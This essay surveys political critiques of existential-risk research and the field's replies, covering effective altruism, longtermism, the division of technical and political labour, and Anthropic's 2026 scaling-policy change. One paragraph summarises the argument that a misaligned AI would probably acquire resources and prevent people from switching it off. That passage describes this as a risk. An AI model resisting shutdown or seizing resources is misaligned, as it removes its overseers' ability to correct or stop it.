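# Defenses of technical prioritization against political critiques of existential-risk research

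## What the political critics charge

Existential-risk studies is a small academic field that began in the early 2000s. Its researchers study how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its prospects, and how to make either less likely. They work on engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and artificial intelligence. For more than a decade, critics have charged that these researchers treat political problems as technical ones, asking how to make a dangerous technology safe but seldom who builds it, who decides and who benefits. The researchers, and the effective altruists who fund and staff much of the field, reply that they already work on politics, that somebody has to specialise in the technical problems and too few people do, and that staying out of party politics protects their judgement and keeps coalitions together.

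### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that hydrogen bombs could cause human extinction, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan gave the same warning about nuclear winter. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field of existential-risk research to 2002, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped the separate dangers under one concept. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Much of the later argument is about the word "potential". In 2013 Bostrom tied it to technological maturity, meaning roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On that definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without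 major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would one that went extinct. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defined existential catastrophe more loosely in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and left it to a future "Long Reflection" to settle what that potential is.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and do whatever helps others most with the money and time available. Ord and William MacAskill founded one of its first organisations, Giving What We Can, in 2009, and asked members to give away at least a tenth of their income. Effective altruists compare causes by importance, tractability (how far effort would help) and neglectedness (how few resources a problem already gets). They also consider marginal value, the good that one more person or dollar would do given what others already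 do. MacAskill's standard example is that the average doctor in a rich country saves many lives, but one extra doctor saves few because the others already do most of the life-saving work.

This reasoning brought the field a great deal of money. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, went through the grants database of Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. As of December 2021, they found $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned extinction, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

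Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a main moral priority. Its defenders reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that they will never live if humanity goes extinct. Bostrom quantified this argument using expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵² people could one day live, then lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would save about 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (Bostrom himself claimed only a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives.) Critics often cite this calculation because its result outweighs any present suffering.

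Many longtermists no longer rely on Bostrom's argument from tiny probabilities. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, accepted much of the criticism of Bostrom but argued that newer versions escape it. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies, such as strong arms control, might cut existential risk by 1–10%. With figures like these, the argument doesn't need tiny probabilities. It doesn't need space settlement either, since trillions of people could still live if humanity never left Earth. Cremer and Kemp reply that other moral theories give reasons to fear extinction but not to rank the far future above everything else. That seems right, but much of the field's work doesn't depend on that ranking. Extinction within a few decades would kill everyone now alive, which is a reason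 to prevent it whatever one thinks about the far future.

### Two meanings of technical prioritization

People on both sides of the dispute use "technical" in two ways. Sometimes the word describes where effort goes, as when a funder pays for engineers before lobbyists. At other times it describes what kind of problem the risk is, as when a writer presents it as a fault in a machine that a better machine would fix.

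People can prioritize technical work on AI safety without believing that the danger has a technical cause, and the reverse is also possible. A funder might believe that commercial rivalry causes most of the danger from AI and still pay for engineers, because engineers who work on safety are scarce. A campaigner might describe the danger purely as a design fault and spend every dollar on lobbying for a ban. Beard and Torres write that many effective altruists chose to work on the "control problem", the problem of building a superintelligent machine whose values match human ones, because they judged it tractable and neglected compared with nuclear security or climate change, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely catastrophe. That choice does not commit them to any theory of where the danger comes from.

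The way people explain a risk can still affect how they rank it. Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argued that Ord and MacAskill give too little reason in their books for treating AI and engineered pathogens as more pressing than climate change. She suspected that AI ranks high because, taken in isolation, it looks like a problem longtermists can treat with the tools they already have. If she is right, people who describe a risk as an engineering fault will rate engineering solutions as tractable, so their ranking will partly reflect how they described the risk. But this is a suspicion about motives, and climate change would score lower on neglectedness anyway.

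The two meanings also matter for judging the replies. An argument that safety engineers are scarce supports hiring more of them, but it doesn't defend a researcher whose account of the danger leaves out the companies and governments that create it.

### Power, inevitability and emergency

Srinivasan made the complaint about power early, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. She objected that MacAskill took the world as given and looked for careful interventions that an individual could make in it, without addressing sources of misery such as debt, war, the exploitation of labour and the workings of international finance. In her account, effective altruists do not try to understand how power works "except to better align" themselves with it. She gave the example of an Oxford student whom MacAskill had helped decide whether to go into politics.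 He took the historical odds that a politically ambitious student on her course would reach Parliament, one in thirty, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked what the same method would give for a would-be anti-capitalist revolutionary. Answering would require a probability and a value for an unrecognisably different world, and nobody has either, so the method favours conventional ambitions, for which records exist.

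Srinivasan granted that effective altruists could in principle back radical change. She noted that Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx while he wrote *Capital*, which is a clear case of earning to give. Some effective altruists have made the same point in their own defence, but Crary rejects it. She argues that people can understand racial or colonial injustice only if they know the history of the institutions that keep reproducing it, and that those who add up well-being from a detached point of view cannot see it. A record of serious political work would largely answer Srinivasan's complaint, but no list of projects would satisfy Crary, because she objects to the method that selects them. Her argument does show that the method needs historical knowledge, but she does not really explain why its users could not get that knowledge from historians.

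Cremer and Kemp took the complaint into existential-risk studies itself. Their target is what they call the techno-utopian approach, a cluster of three beliefs:

- transhumanism, the view that there is value in becoming more than human through technology;
- total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, including by creating more happy people;
- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effect on the long-run future.

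They present the cluster as an ideal type and concede that not every author accepts every part of it.

According to Cremer and Kemp, writers in this tradition tend to assume that dangerous technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that, unless development stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Others reach a similar conclusion on political grounds, arguing that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies. A researcher who expects the technology to come has little reason to study what drives it, or how to keep people out of its path. The remaining option is to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing down dangerous ones, a policy its advocates call differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp ask why steering many interlinked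 technologies across the whole world should be easier than banning a few. They point to the 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War and seems to have curbed further research. The convention is some evidence that states can give up a technology, but it is only one case, and weather weapons had no large commercial market.

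Cremer and Kemp's stronger example concerns AI. Ord ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk this century and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help. Yet he recommends research into alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend) rather than moratoria or transparency measures. Cremer and Kemp add that existential-risk researchers are often more willing to stop dangerous research in biology. Bans may look more feasible there, or AI may matter too much to the future these researchers hope for. Cremer and Kemp lean towards the second, less flattering explanation, but they have no evidence that decides between the two.

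They also borrow a more elaborate idea of risk from climate science, which divides it into four parts: the hazard itself, people's vulnerability to it, their exposure to it, and the harm that the response may do. They argue that existential-risk writers mostly study hazards. The response worries them most, because they think governments have a "Stomp Reflex", a habit of answering threats with emergency powers that outlive the emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. The critics cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They fear that talk of human extinction would justify greater emergency powers than any of these threats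 did.

The critics cite Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which considers what a civilisation would need if some cheap invention let almost anyone destroy it. His answer included preventive policing and worldwide real-time surveillance, with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. Cremer and Kemp accept that some readers take this as a thought experiment, but they note that he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Belfield, who defends the field, rejects the proposal on factual grounds. The existential risks so far have come from state militaries and large companies, he says, so watching individuals would gain little. Cremer and Kemp say nearly the same, and add that these groups often run the surveillance themselves. The two sides therefore agree about where the risks have come from, but differ over how much the field is to blame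 for a paper that many of its members reject.

The historical examples offered as evidence of harmful responses show that governments abuse emergencies, but in none of them did a government act on the advice of existential-risk scholars. Cremer and Kemp claim only that others could easily co-opt the field's logic, as Stalin did with Marx's. They judge the techno-utopian approach especially prone to harmful responses, but they expressly do not compare it with any alternative.

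Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, approach the same danger from security studies, the branch of international relations that deals with war and threats. They were responding to Nathan Sears, a scholar who worked on both existential risk and international relations. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wanted governments to adopt a new security policy that would protect humankind, as national security protects a state. Hobson and Corry read the proposal through securitization theory, on which Sears himself drew. In that theory, leaders who successfully present something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value win permission for measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

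Hobson and Corry see several problems with making the whole species something to be secured. "Humanity" sounds neutral, but people have long disputed who belongs to it, and colonisers classed some peoples with nature as savages. Speaking of one humanity also hides how unequally people produce extreme risks and suffer from them. Risks, unlike direct and looming threats, may be distant and uncertain, so a government that takes emergency measures against risks may never find a reason to stop. National security's habits of keeping secrets and dividing people into us and them may also persist at a planetary scale. Hobson and Corry fear that "a global security elite" working within the existing international hierarchy will decide what humanity is and how to secure it, and that powerful states will pass off their own interests as everyone's.

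Sears warned that applying the national-security frame could make existential threats worse, so he wanted a different one. Hobson and Corry credit him with making explicit what others in the field had assumed. Because no state has adopted existential security, they write throughout about what it might become.

### Five objections to one laboratory

The critics' arguments overlap, and defenders often answer one but miss another, so it helps to separate them. Suppose a company is training an AI system more capable than any before it. Its alignment team tries to make the system do what its developers intend. A foundation funded with technology money pays outside academics to work on the same problem, and the company's executives brief ministers on the danger of losing control of such systems.

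The *causes objection* is that the field ignores the political and economic forces that produce the risks. For example, when an alignment team studies why a system might pursue the wrong aims, a critic asks why the company is building it at all, and points to investors, a rival two months behind and a government that wants a military lead. To answer, defenders would have to show that the field studies those forces and acts on them, or that the technical work lowers the risk even if the forces persist.

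The *legitimacy objection* is the charge that a small, unrepresentative group decides for humanity which risks and futures count. A few laboratory directors and researchers judge that the promised benefits are worth some chance of disaster, and the other people who would suffer the disaster have no say. To show how unusual the field's outlook is, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% were men. Both figures are proxies, since neither survey sampled existential-risk researchers. They want citizens' assemblies to judge the field's policy proposals, and scholars to separate the science of extinction from arguments about which futures are good. They also grant that nearly everyone thinks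 extinction is bad, and that disagreement begins after that. Defenders would answer by showing that the people who bear the risk can refuse it, or that the field relies only on judgements almost everybody shares. Belfield rightly adds that future generations have no vote either, though someone alive now still has to speak for them.

The *misuse objection* is that talk of existential threats can justify emergency powers, surveillance or domination. After the executives' briefing, ministers might classify the research, put the laboratory under military control and monitor everyone who buys the relevant computer chips. Or the company might argue that the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to hold. An adequate answer would name limits on such powers that would bind even officials who wanted to abuse them, and show that researchers in the field argue for those limits as firmly as they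 argue for action.

The *distraction objection* is that attention to extinction takes attention or resources from present harms. Ministers discussing a machine that may one day escape control, for example, might neglect software that its maker already sells to employers and that may be rejecting qualified applicants. Srinivasan put the general complaint as a question: why pay for anti-malarial nets when there is a robot apocalypse to halt? Part of this objection is empirical, and defenders could answer it with experiments or other measurements showing that concern about extinction does not draw money, laws or public attention away from present harms. Such results would not answer Crary, who objects to the ranking itself, which places a climate disaster that kills billions below a less likely disaster that kills everybody.

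The *dependence objection* is the charge that reliance on a few donors and companies limits what the field can study or say. Alignment teams are paid by the companies whose plans they might need to oppose. Academics outside those companies depend on foundations, which can decline to renew a grant without giving reasons. Cremer and Kemp name some of the people behind the money. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Kemp worked. Crary adds the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism before the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. None of this proves that money changed anyone's conclusions, and the closest thing to direct evidence comes from insiders. Beard and Torres write that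 researchers may have censored their own criticism for fear that resources would go elsewhere. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer recalled disputes with colleagues over whether funders would drop her, Kemp and their institutions because of the paper. Defenders could answer with cases in which researchers published findings that hurt their funders' interests and kept their funding, but self-censored work would still be hard to count because it leaves no record.

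Answering one objection can strengthen another. If an elected government took over the laboratory, voters would have some influence over its decisions, but the government would control a powerful system and have a reason for secrecy.

### Who is on which side

Ord and MacAskill are the best-known defenders, but Belfield has answered the political charges most directly in the works discussed here. The defenders disagree among themselves. Belfield, who worked at the same Cambridge centre as Kemp, disagrees with Ord's ranking of climate change, nuclear weapons and collapse. Peter Singer, whose essay on famine inspired effective altruism, doubts that we live at a uniquely decisive moment and would rather help people out of poverty now. His view is close to the critics' on distraction, though he differs greatly from them on method.

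The critics are just as mixed. Crary writes as an opponent of the whole enterprise. Srinivasan reviewed effective altruism from outside, though she mentions that halfway through MacAskill's book she set up a regular donation to a charity he recommends. Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when she and Kemp published their paper. They call the study of human extinction vital but want it done differently. Hobson is at the Cambridge centre too, and he and SJ Beard edited the 2024 anthology of research on global risk that reprints the paper. The summary that precedes it there ties the dominant approach to the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk. The preceding chapter is the history by Beard and Emile Torres, whose attack on longtermism Belfield had answered.

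## The reply that the field already works on politics

Effective altruists first faced the causes objection over their charity. Critics said they paid for malaria nets but did not try to change the institutions that keep people poor. Effective altruists replied that nothing in their method rules out political work, and that many of them already do it. Defenders of existential-risk research now say much the same.

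### Openness in principle

Robert Wiblin made both points in *Effective altruists love systemic change*, a 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He reasoned that effective altruists want whatever improves the world most, and that broad legal, cultural or political change might do that. The changes he thought promising included a price on all greenhouse gas emissions, rules to stop banks from passing the cost of their risks to governments, and more international funding for controlling contagious disease.

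Wiblin also explained why outsiders might get the wrong impression. Effective altruists usually favour gradual reform over revolution, and he read history as showing that sudden upheavals have mostly made things worse. They also prefer reforms that have a chance of passing. He was enthusiastic about open borders but admitted that they might be impossible to achieve, and years earlier he had argued that American gun control was a poor use of activists' time.

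In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) responds to critics who say that effective altruists are incapable of seeing the need for systemic change. He argues that if a critic's total evidence suggests that attempting such change is a better bet than safer alternatives, the principles of effective altruism already recommend the attempt. If it doesn't, the critic has no basis for preferring it. He concludes that in neither case does the critic have "a coherent objection to EA principles". He accepts evidence other than randomised trials, so someone who believes that civil-rights activism vastly improved society can cite that record in favour of similar activism today.

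The dilemma gives Chappell an answer to Srinivasan's question about the would-be revolutionary. He says that someone with no idea what would follow from becoming a revolutionary has little reason to do it, particularly if the same effort would save a life. That seems right, but the dilemma starts from evidence the critic already has, while the causes objection is partly about evidence that nobody in the field has looked for.

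Suppose a foundation's grant officers all trained in machine learning, and they receive one proposal to test a new alignment method and another to study how cloud-computing contracts push laboratories to release models early. The officers can judge the first in an afternoon but don't know whom to ask about the second. Although they are open to funding either, they will probably fund the alignment test.

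Chappell's paper can't show how often this happens, because he defends the principles and leaves aside effective altruism "as it actually exists", a question he thinks has little philosophical interest. He also sets aside disagreements with people who believe that abolishing capitalism is the best way to improve the world, writing that he wouldn't know where to begin with them. A philosopher may reasonably do that, but a funder who did the same would leave a political option unexamined.

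*Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman 2025) gives a similar two-part answer and adds an example. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake, and the townspeople are building a fence around it. A volunteer can help with the fence, where one more person will make no difference, or serve as a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman thinks it would be wrong to choose the fence. He compares most political activism to working on the fence, and says that effective altruists already have reason to take part in activism when it would do the most good.

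The example suits malaria, where a donor can act as a lifeguard, but not human extinction. An alignment researcher and an arms-control negotiator are both building the fence, and neither can point to particular people their work has saved. Freiman's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the researcher, though there may be other reasons.

### Who works on policy, and on what

Wiblin supported his claim about practice with nine examples, from Open Philanthropy's grants on immigration and criminal justice to lobbying for animal welfare. Only one concerned existential risk. He wrote that three organisations, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre, took a big interest in government policy, especially the regulation of new technologies and institutions that help states cooperate. He named no project or result, so the evidence he gave in 2015 was thin for existential-risk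 studies.

Belfield gave a better answer six years later, though in passing. He blames state militaries and large companies for the existential risks so far and expects them to be the source of danger from new biotechnology and from AI powerful enough to transform society, so he says prevention efforts should focus on them. This political account of where the danger comes from doesn't fit the picture of a field that sees only faulty machines.

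The reply is also incomplete. Belfield names the actors but doesn't say why they act as they do, which is mostly what the causes objection is about. He also does little to answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint about inevitability, since he too assumes that technological development as a whole is hard or impossible to stop, though he grants that others may reasonably question this.

Other defenders say the critics have mistaken one set of views for the whole field. They point out that longtermists include leftists and libertarians, religious believers, and people who reject utilitarianism, and that many have no interest in transhumanism. Chappell likewise says critics tend not to know how much effective altruists disagree. This fairly answers anyone who treats Bostrom's opinions as the field's programme. But a movement with a wide range of political views could still spend nearly all its money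 on engineers, so it helps to look at what people are paid to do.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed the AI safety organisations he could find and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents. He counted about 600 in technical research, which includes studying the internals of AI models and testing their capabilities, and about 500 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45% in three years.

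The rise is probably smaller than that. McAleese also estimates that non-technical staff have grown by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a workforce of 500 in 2025 would have been nearly 230 in 2022, more than twice his count at the time. Growth sped up around 2023, but the earlier count probably missed people too.

The 2025 count is too low in some places and too high in others. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told him that he had counted too few people there and had left out Chinese groups and the many academics who work on safety without using the label. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 non-technical staff said that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the governance of very advanced AI, and McAleese offered to lower the figure.

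It matters more who the 500 are. They include about 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at the British government's AI Security Institute, all public employees, and about 15 at the AI Now Institute, which is better known for criticising large AI companies than for worrying about extinction. Defenders who cite the total as proof of their own political work are therefore counting some of their critics' work as theirs. But about 80 people work for groups McAleese classes as advocacy, including 20 at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful systems. Cremer and Kemp had faulted Ord for passing over moratoria, and some people in the field now campaign for one full-time.

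So AI safety no longer consists only of engineers, if it ever did. The figures are much weaker evidence of what the policy staff study. Someone who drafts testing standards for new models does political work in the ordinary sense, but could do it for years without asking why companies race to release those models.

Crary (2024) still holds that effective altruism "rarely recommends social change" and so reinforces the status quo, which she thinks partly explains why it attracts so much money. If laws on AI count as social change, several hundred policy staff are evidence against her. But she seems to want deeper change, since she complains that effective altruists neglect the political roots of misery and injustice, and nobody could tell from a head count how many of the 500 work on those.

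### Syme's version of the objection

In *Charity vs Revolution*, Timothy Syme set out to state the systemic-change objection more charitably than its defenders usually had. In the discussion that followed, *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* (2019), he described the general form of the objection as the claim that effective altruists underestimate how much they need a somewhat speculative analysis of society as a whole, including its history and the causes of its problems. According to the objection, without this analysis they may support projects that are not the best available, or that help to preserve the system causing the harm.

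Syme's version is socialist, but he says people with quite different politics could make the same complaint. Someone who thinks markets and economic growth ended most poverty could fault effective altruists for buying malaria nets instead of studying how countries get rich. The objection is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a low opinion of capitalism.

Effective altruists had often called such criticism vague because critics spoke of changing the system but seldom said what they would put in its place, how anyone would get there, or how likely that was. Syme answered that the subject is uncertain but that effective altruists cannot avoid it either. Anyone who compares charity with political action has to judge how collective efforts succeed or fail, and no experiment will settle that. He complained that effective altruists had ignored the academic study of social movements,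 which addresses this question. He also thought a numerical estimate was possible. An early draft of his article included a rough calculation based on how much one person could contribute to a revolution, how likely socialism was to come about and work, and how much better it would be. He removed it after review because it seemed to contradict his defence of qualitative evidence.

Some of the effective altruists who replied wanted something they could check. One, who had never heard of social-movement studies, asked for two exemplary papers and promised to read them. Syme, half joking, recommended the first volume of Marx's *Capital* and a book by Lenin, and later added that hardly anyone changes their worldview because of two papers. Another reader objected that Syme had asked people to trust a literature without giving them a reason to, and that the same words could be used to defend Scientology.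 A third thought there was less than a 1% chance that socialism would have done better than the world's actual record since 1950.

The readers were right to ask. People choosing among many causes can't spend twenty hours on each, and Syme gave them little reason to spend that long on his. But the exchange also shows that openness was conditional, since political analysis got a hearing only if someone could put it into a few pages for readers who already thought in probabilities. Syme's point also applies to the 1% figure, which is a judgement about history expressed as a number, since nobody can rerun the twentieth century under socialism.

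Syme says only that effective altruists are on the same footing as people with other worldviews and should be humbler. That doesn't show that they are wrong about any particular cause, and he offers no political project that is clearly better than what they fund.

### The pull of measurable results

Wiblin wrote that his organisation and the charity evaluator GiveWell started where the evidence was strongest, with things like malaria nets, and that this had prepared them to assess political change, which is usually harder to test by experiment. Gabriel, in a survey of effective altruism's critics, reports that activists and aid workers suspect its methods are biased and lead it to mistaken conclusions. Chappell replies that anyone who recognises a harmful bias towards measurable results, and who wants to do the most good, has to correct for it. He adds that effective altruist funders already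 support speculative work on existential risk.

The last point is strong for this field because nobody has ever measured a fall in the probability of human extinction. Funders who insisted on hard evidence of lives saved would have paid for neither alignment research nor AI policy, so a simple preference for numbers can't explain why funders might favour alignment research.

Funders who can't observe the outcomes they care about may have a subtler preference for projects whose progress they can observe. An alignment researcher can run an experiment, see within weeks whether it worked, and let others repeat it. A policy researcher may wait years for a law and never learn whether her report influenced it. Non-technical staff now make up nearly half of McAleese's count, so this preference can't be overwhelming. Within policy work, it could still favour a testing standard over a study of corporate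 power.

Some political campaigns achieve almost nothing until they are big enough to win. Broi, in *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"*, argues that effective altruists overlook such cases when they fund one cause until extra money does less good and then move to the next. Freiman has a solution for donors who would give if enough others did. An organiser collects pledges and takes the money only if the total reaches the amount needed; otherwise the donors keep it and receive a small bonus. This could work for a campaign with a known price, such as the final push for a bill, but nobody knows what it would cost to stop a race between AI companies.

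Freiman puts the burden of evidence on radical critics. He cites GiveWell's figures, according to which $2 billion from more than 125,000 donors has saved over 200,000 lives, and asks the critics to show that anti-capitalist politics would have done more with the money. This is a fair challenge to someone who wants to divert money from malaria nets, but alignment researchers couldn't meet it either. Funders paid for their work because the argument for it seemed plausible, and the money then allowed people to develop that argument. Chappell is confident that large funders would support systemic change if they saw compelling evidence that it would do more good, but they didn't require such evidence before funding alignment.

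The reply therefore defeats the broad form of the causes objection, at least for AI. Effective altruists can favour political work without giving up their principles, hundreds of people do such work, and Belfield's account of the danger starts with governments and companies. But the reply doesn't show whether the field studies why those governments and companies take the risks, or whether remedies that would leave them with less money or power are developed as patiently as technical ones. Defenders could supply better evidence by publishing more of the comparisons in which a political option lost. Wiblin did this in an old post on gun control, which gave activists his reasons, whether or not he was right.

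## Division of labour and the separability of technical problems

Defenders can grant that someone should study why governments and companies take risks with AI, but deny that alignment researchers should do it. Many cardiologists never campaign against smoking, and hardly anyone faults them, because other people do. On this view, the objection that alignment research neglects the causes of risk applies to how the field as a whole divides its staff, and gives no particular engineer a reason to change jobs.

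Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A risk such as losing control of AI has technical parts and political parts.
2. People differ in skill, so some do technical work better and others do political work better.
3. People can work on the parts separately and combine the results later.
4. Others will do the political part.
5. Technical researchers may therefore leave the political part to them.

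Critics' main complaint is that the risks have political parts, and few would dispute that people differ in skill. They do dispute that the technical and political parts can be separated so easily, and that anyone is reliably doing the political work. The conclusion is also modest, since it justifies researchers in specialising but not in ranking technical work above political work or claiming that the danger has a technical cause.

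### An engineer and a political scientist

Suppose that in a year an engineer can produce 10 units of technical work or 4 of political work, and a political scientist can produce 2 or 6. Suppose also that success equals total technical output multiplied by total political output, since each is useless without the other. A safety method that no company adopts achieves nothing, and neither does a law that requires a method nobody has invented.

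| Who works, and how | Technical | Political | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both specialise | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Both split the year evenly | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Engineer alone, specialised | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer alone, year split evenly | 5 | 2 | 10 |

When the engineer and the political scientist both work, specialising doubles the result. If the political scientist leaves, the engineer achieves nothing by continuing to specialise, and she would do better to spend half her time on political work, even though she is bad at it.

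With these numbers, the researcher should do technical work all year if others supply at least 4 units of political work, which is as much as she could produce by working on politics full-time. If they supply only 2 units, she should spend a quarter of her year on politics, though this raises success only from 20 to 22.5.

The engineer can also have good reason to specialise when she isn't sure the political scientist will turn up. Suppose she has to plan her year before she knows. If she specialises, success will be 60 if he comes and 0 if he doesn't. If she splits her year, it will be 40 or 10. On average, specialising is better whenever the chance that he comes is above one in three, so defenders can say that the argument doesn't require certainty about what others will do. But an engineer who specialises when that chance is only slightly over one in three accepts a nearly two-in-three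 chance of achieving nothing, and someone who cares about avoiding the worst outcome might reasonably refuse.

The calculation also changes for a group. If ten such engineers and one political scientist all specialise, success is 100 times 6, or 600. If four of the engineers move into politics, it is 60 times 22, or 1,320, even though each of the four is worse at politics than at engineering. So a field can have too many engineers even when all of them are doing the job they are best at. McAleese's staff estimates don't suggest that AI safety is that unbalanced.

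This all depends on multiplying the two outputs. If success were their sum, the engineer should specialise whatever anyone else did, because alone she would achieve 10 by specialising and only 7 by splitting her year. Real safety work probably falls between the two cases. A training method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it sell better, so companies will adopt it without political pressure, but somebody usually has to insist on a method that delays a release by months.

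### Is the problem the same whoever builds the system?

The best reason to think that the technical problem can be separated from the political ones is that a misaligned system would be dangerous whoever built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue along these lines in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust an enormous number of a modern AI system's internal parameters until it does well in training, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those parameters what the system would pursue if it became far more capable than its makers. Whatever its aims, acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off would probably help it achieve them. None of these steps depends on the builder's nationality or motives, so a public laboratory with admirable staff would face the same difficulty as a company racing for profit.

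The claim that technical problems can be separated from political ones seems right, within limits. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal workings should work on similar models in San Francisco and in Beijing, and a researcher doesn't need a theory of capitalism to find it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, rather than concluding that people should concentrate on alignment research. They think researchers are nowhere near a solution, and they base their case for political action on the claim that every builder faces the same unsolved problem. That claim doesn't establish whether developers will wait for a solution.

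Critics say that politics decides whether developers use a safety method, how fast they build, and whose intentions the finished system follows. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, go further and treat AI systems as "inseparable from" their political, corporate and social surroundings. They assume this in a note on terminology without arguing for it, so it can't settle the dispute. They also use Ord's more useful concept of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as a war between great powers might. They suggest that a growing sense of an arms race between states could be a risk factor, by discouraging safety precautions and hindering international cooperation. They think a race between a state and a large technology company could lead to similar corner-cutting.

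Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use a distinction between three ways AI can do harm. Someone can misuse a system, a system can fail by accident, or its existence can change the environment around it in dangerous ways, for instance by making rival governments more suspicious of each other. Alignment research mainly deals with accidents. Their paper describes plausible routes to disaster without estimating how likely any of them is, and they accept that unaligned general AI might also be a danger.

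The point about intentions follows from what alignment means, so it needs no evidence. A perfect alignment method would work as well for a dictator as for a hospital.

Some people who began as technical researchers now describe the risk in terms the critics would recognise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was working on AI safety by 2016, before the company existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. In his account, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back, or a law will make them, when something looks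 wrong. An alignment researcher can study training methods and model internals without paying attention to politics, but her warning that something looks wrong will achieve little if the company won't hold the model back.

It seems that researchers can usually discover a safety method without doing politics, but whether anyone uses it depends on politics. Discovery and use aren't entirely separate, though, since companies also decide which models outside researchers may examine and for how long.

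### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's conduct is a good test. In September 2023 the company, which makes the Claude models, became the first to publish a framework that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. If a model could seriously help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. It presented the framework as a commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

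Anthropic replaced that framework on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do and, separately, more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one developer stopped to install safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

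That reasoning counts against separability. How much protection Anthropic will apply to its most capable future models now depends partly on what its rivals do. The company says it will delay a model that lacks a strong safety case in two situations. The first is when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and that delay lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its serious competitors can make strong safety cases. An engineer at Anthropic could do the same work whatever its rivals did, but whether the company waited for her results would depend on the competition.

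Anthropic benefits commercially from this conclusion, so its word alone isn't strong evidence. But Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, also think the collective action problem is real (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI).

The company's explanation for the change also bears on the premise that others will do the political part. Few organisations have relied on that premise so openly. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that in 2023 it had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to provide, and had hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help. Two and a half years later, it reported that this hope had been disappointed, as governments had moved slowly and policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic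 growth. It now calls government engagement a long-term project that doesn't happen by itself as AI improves.

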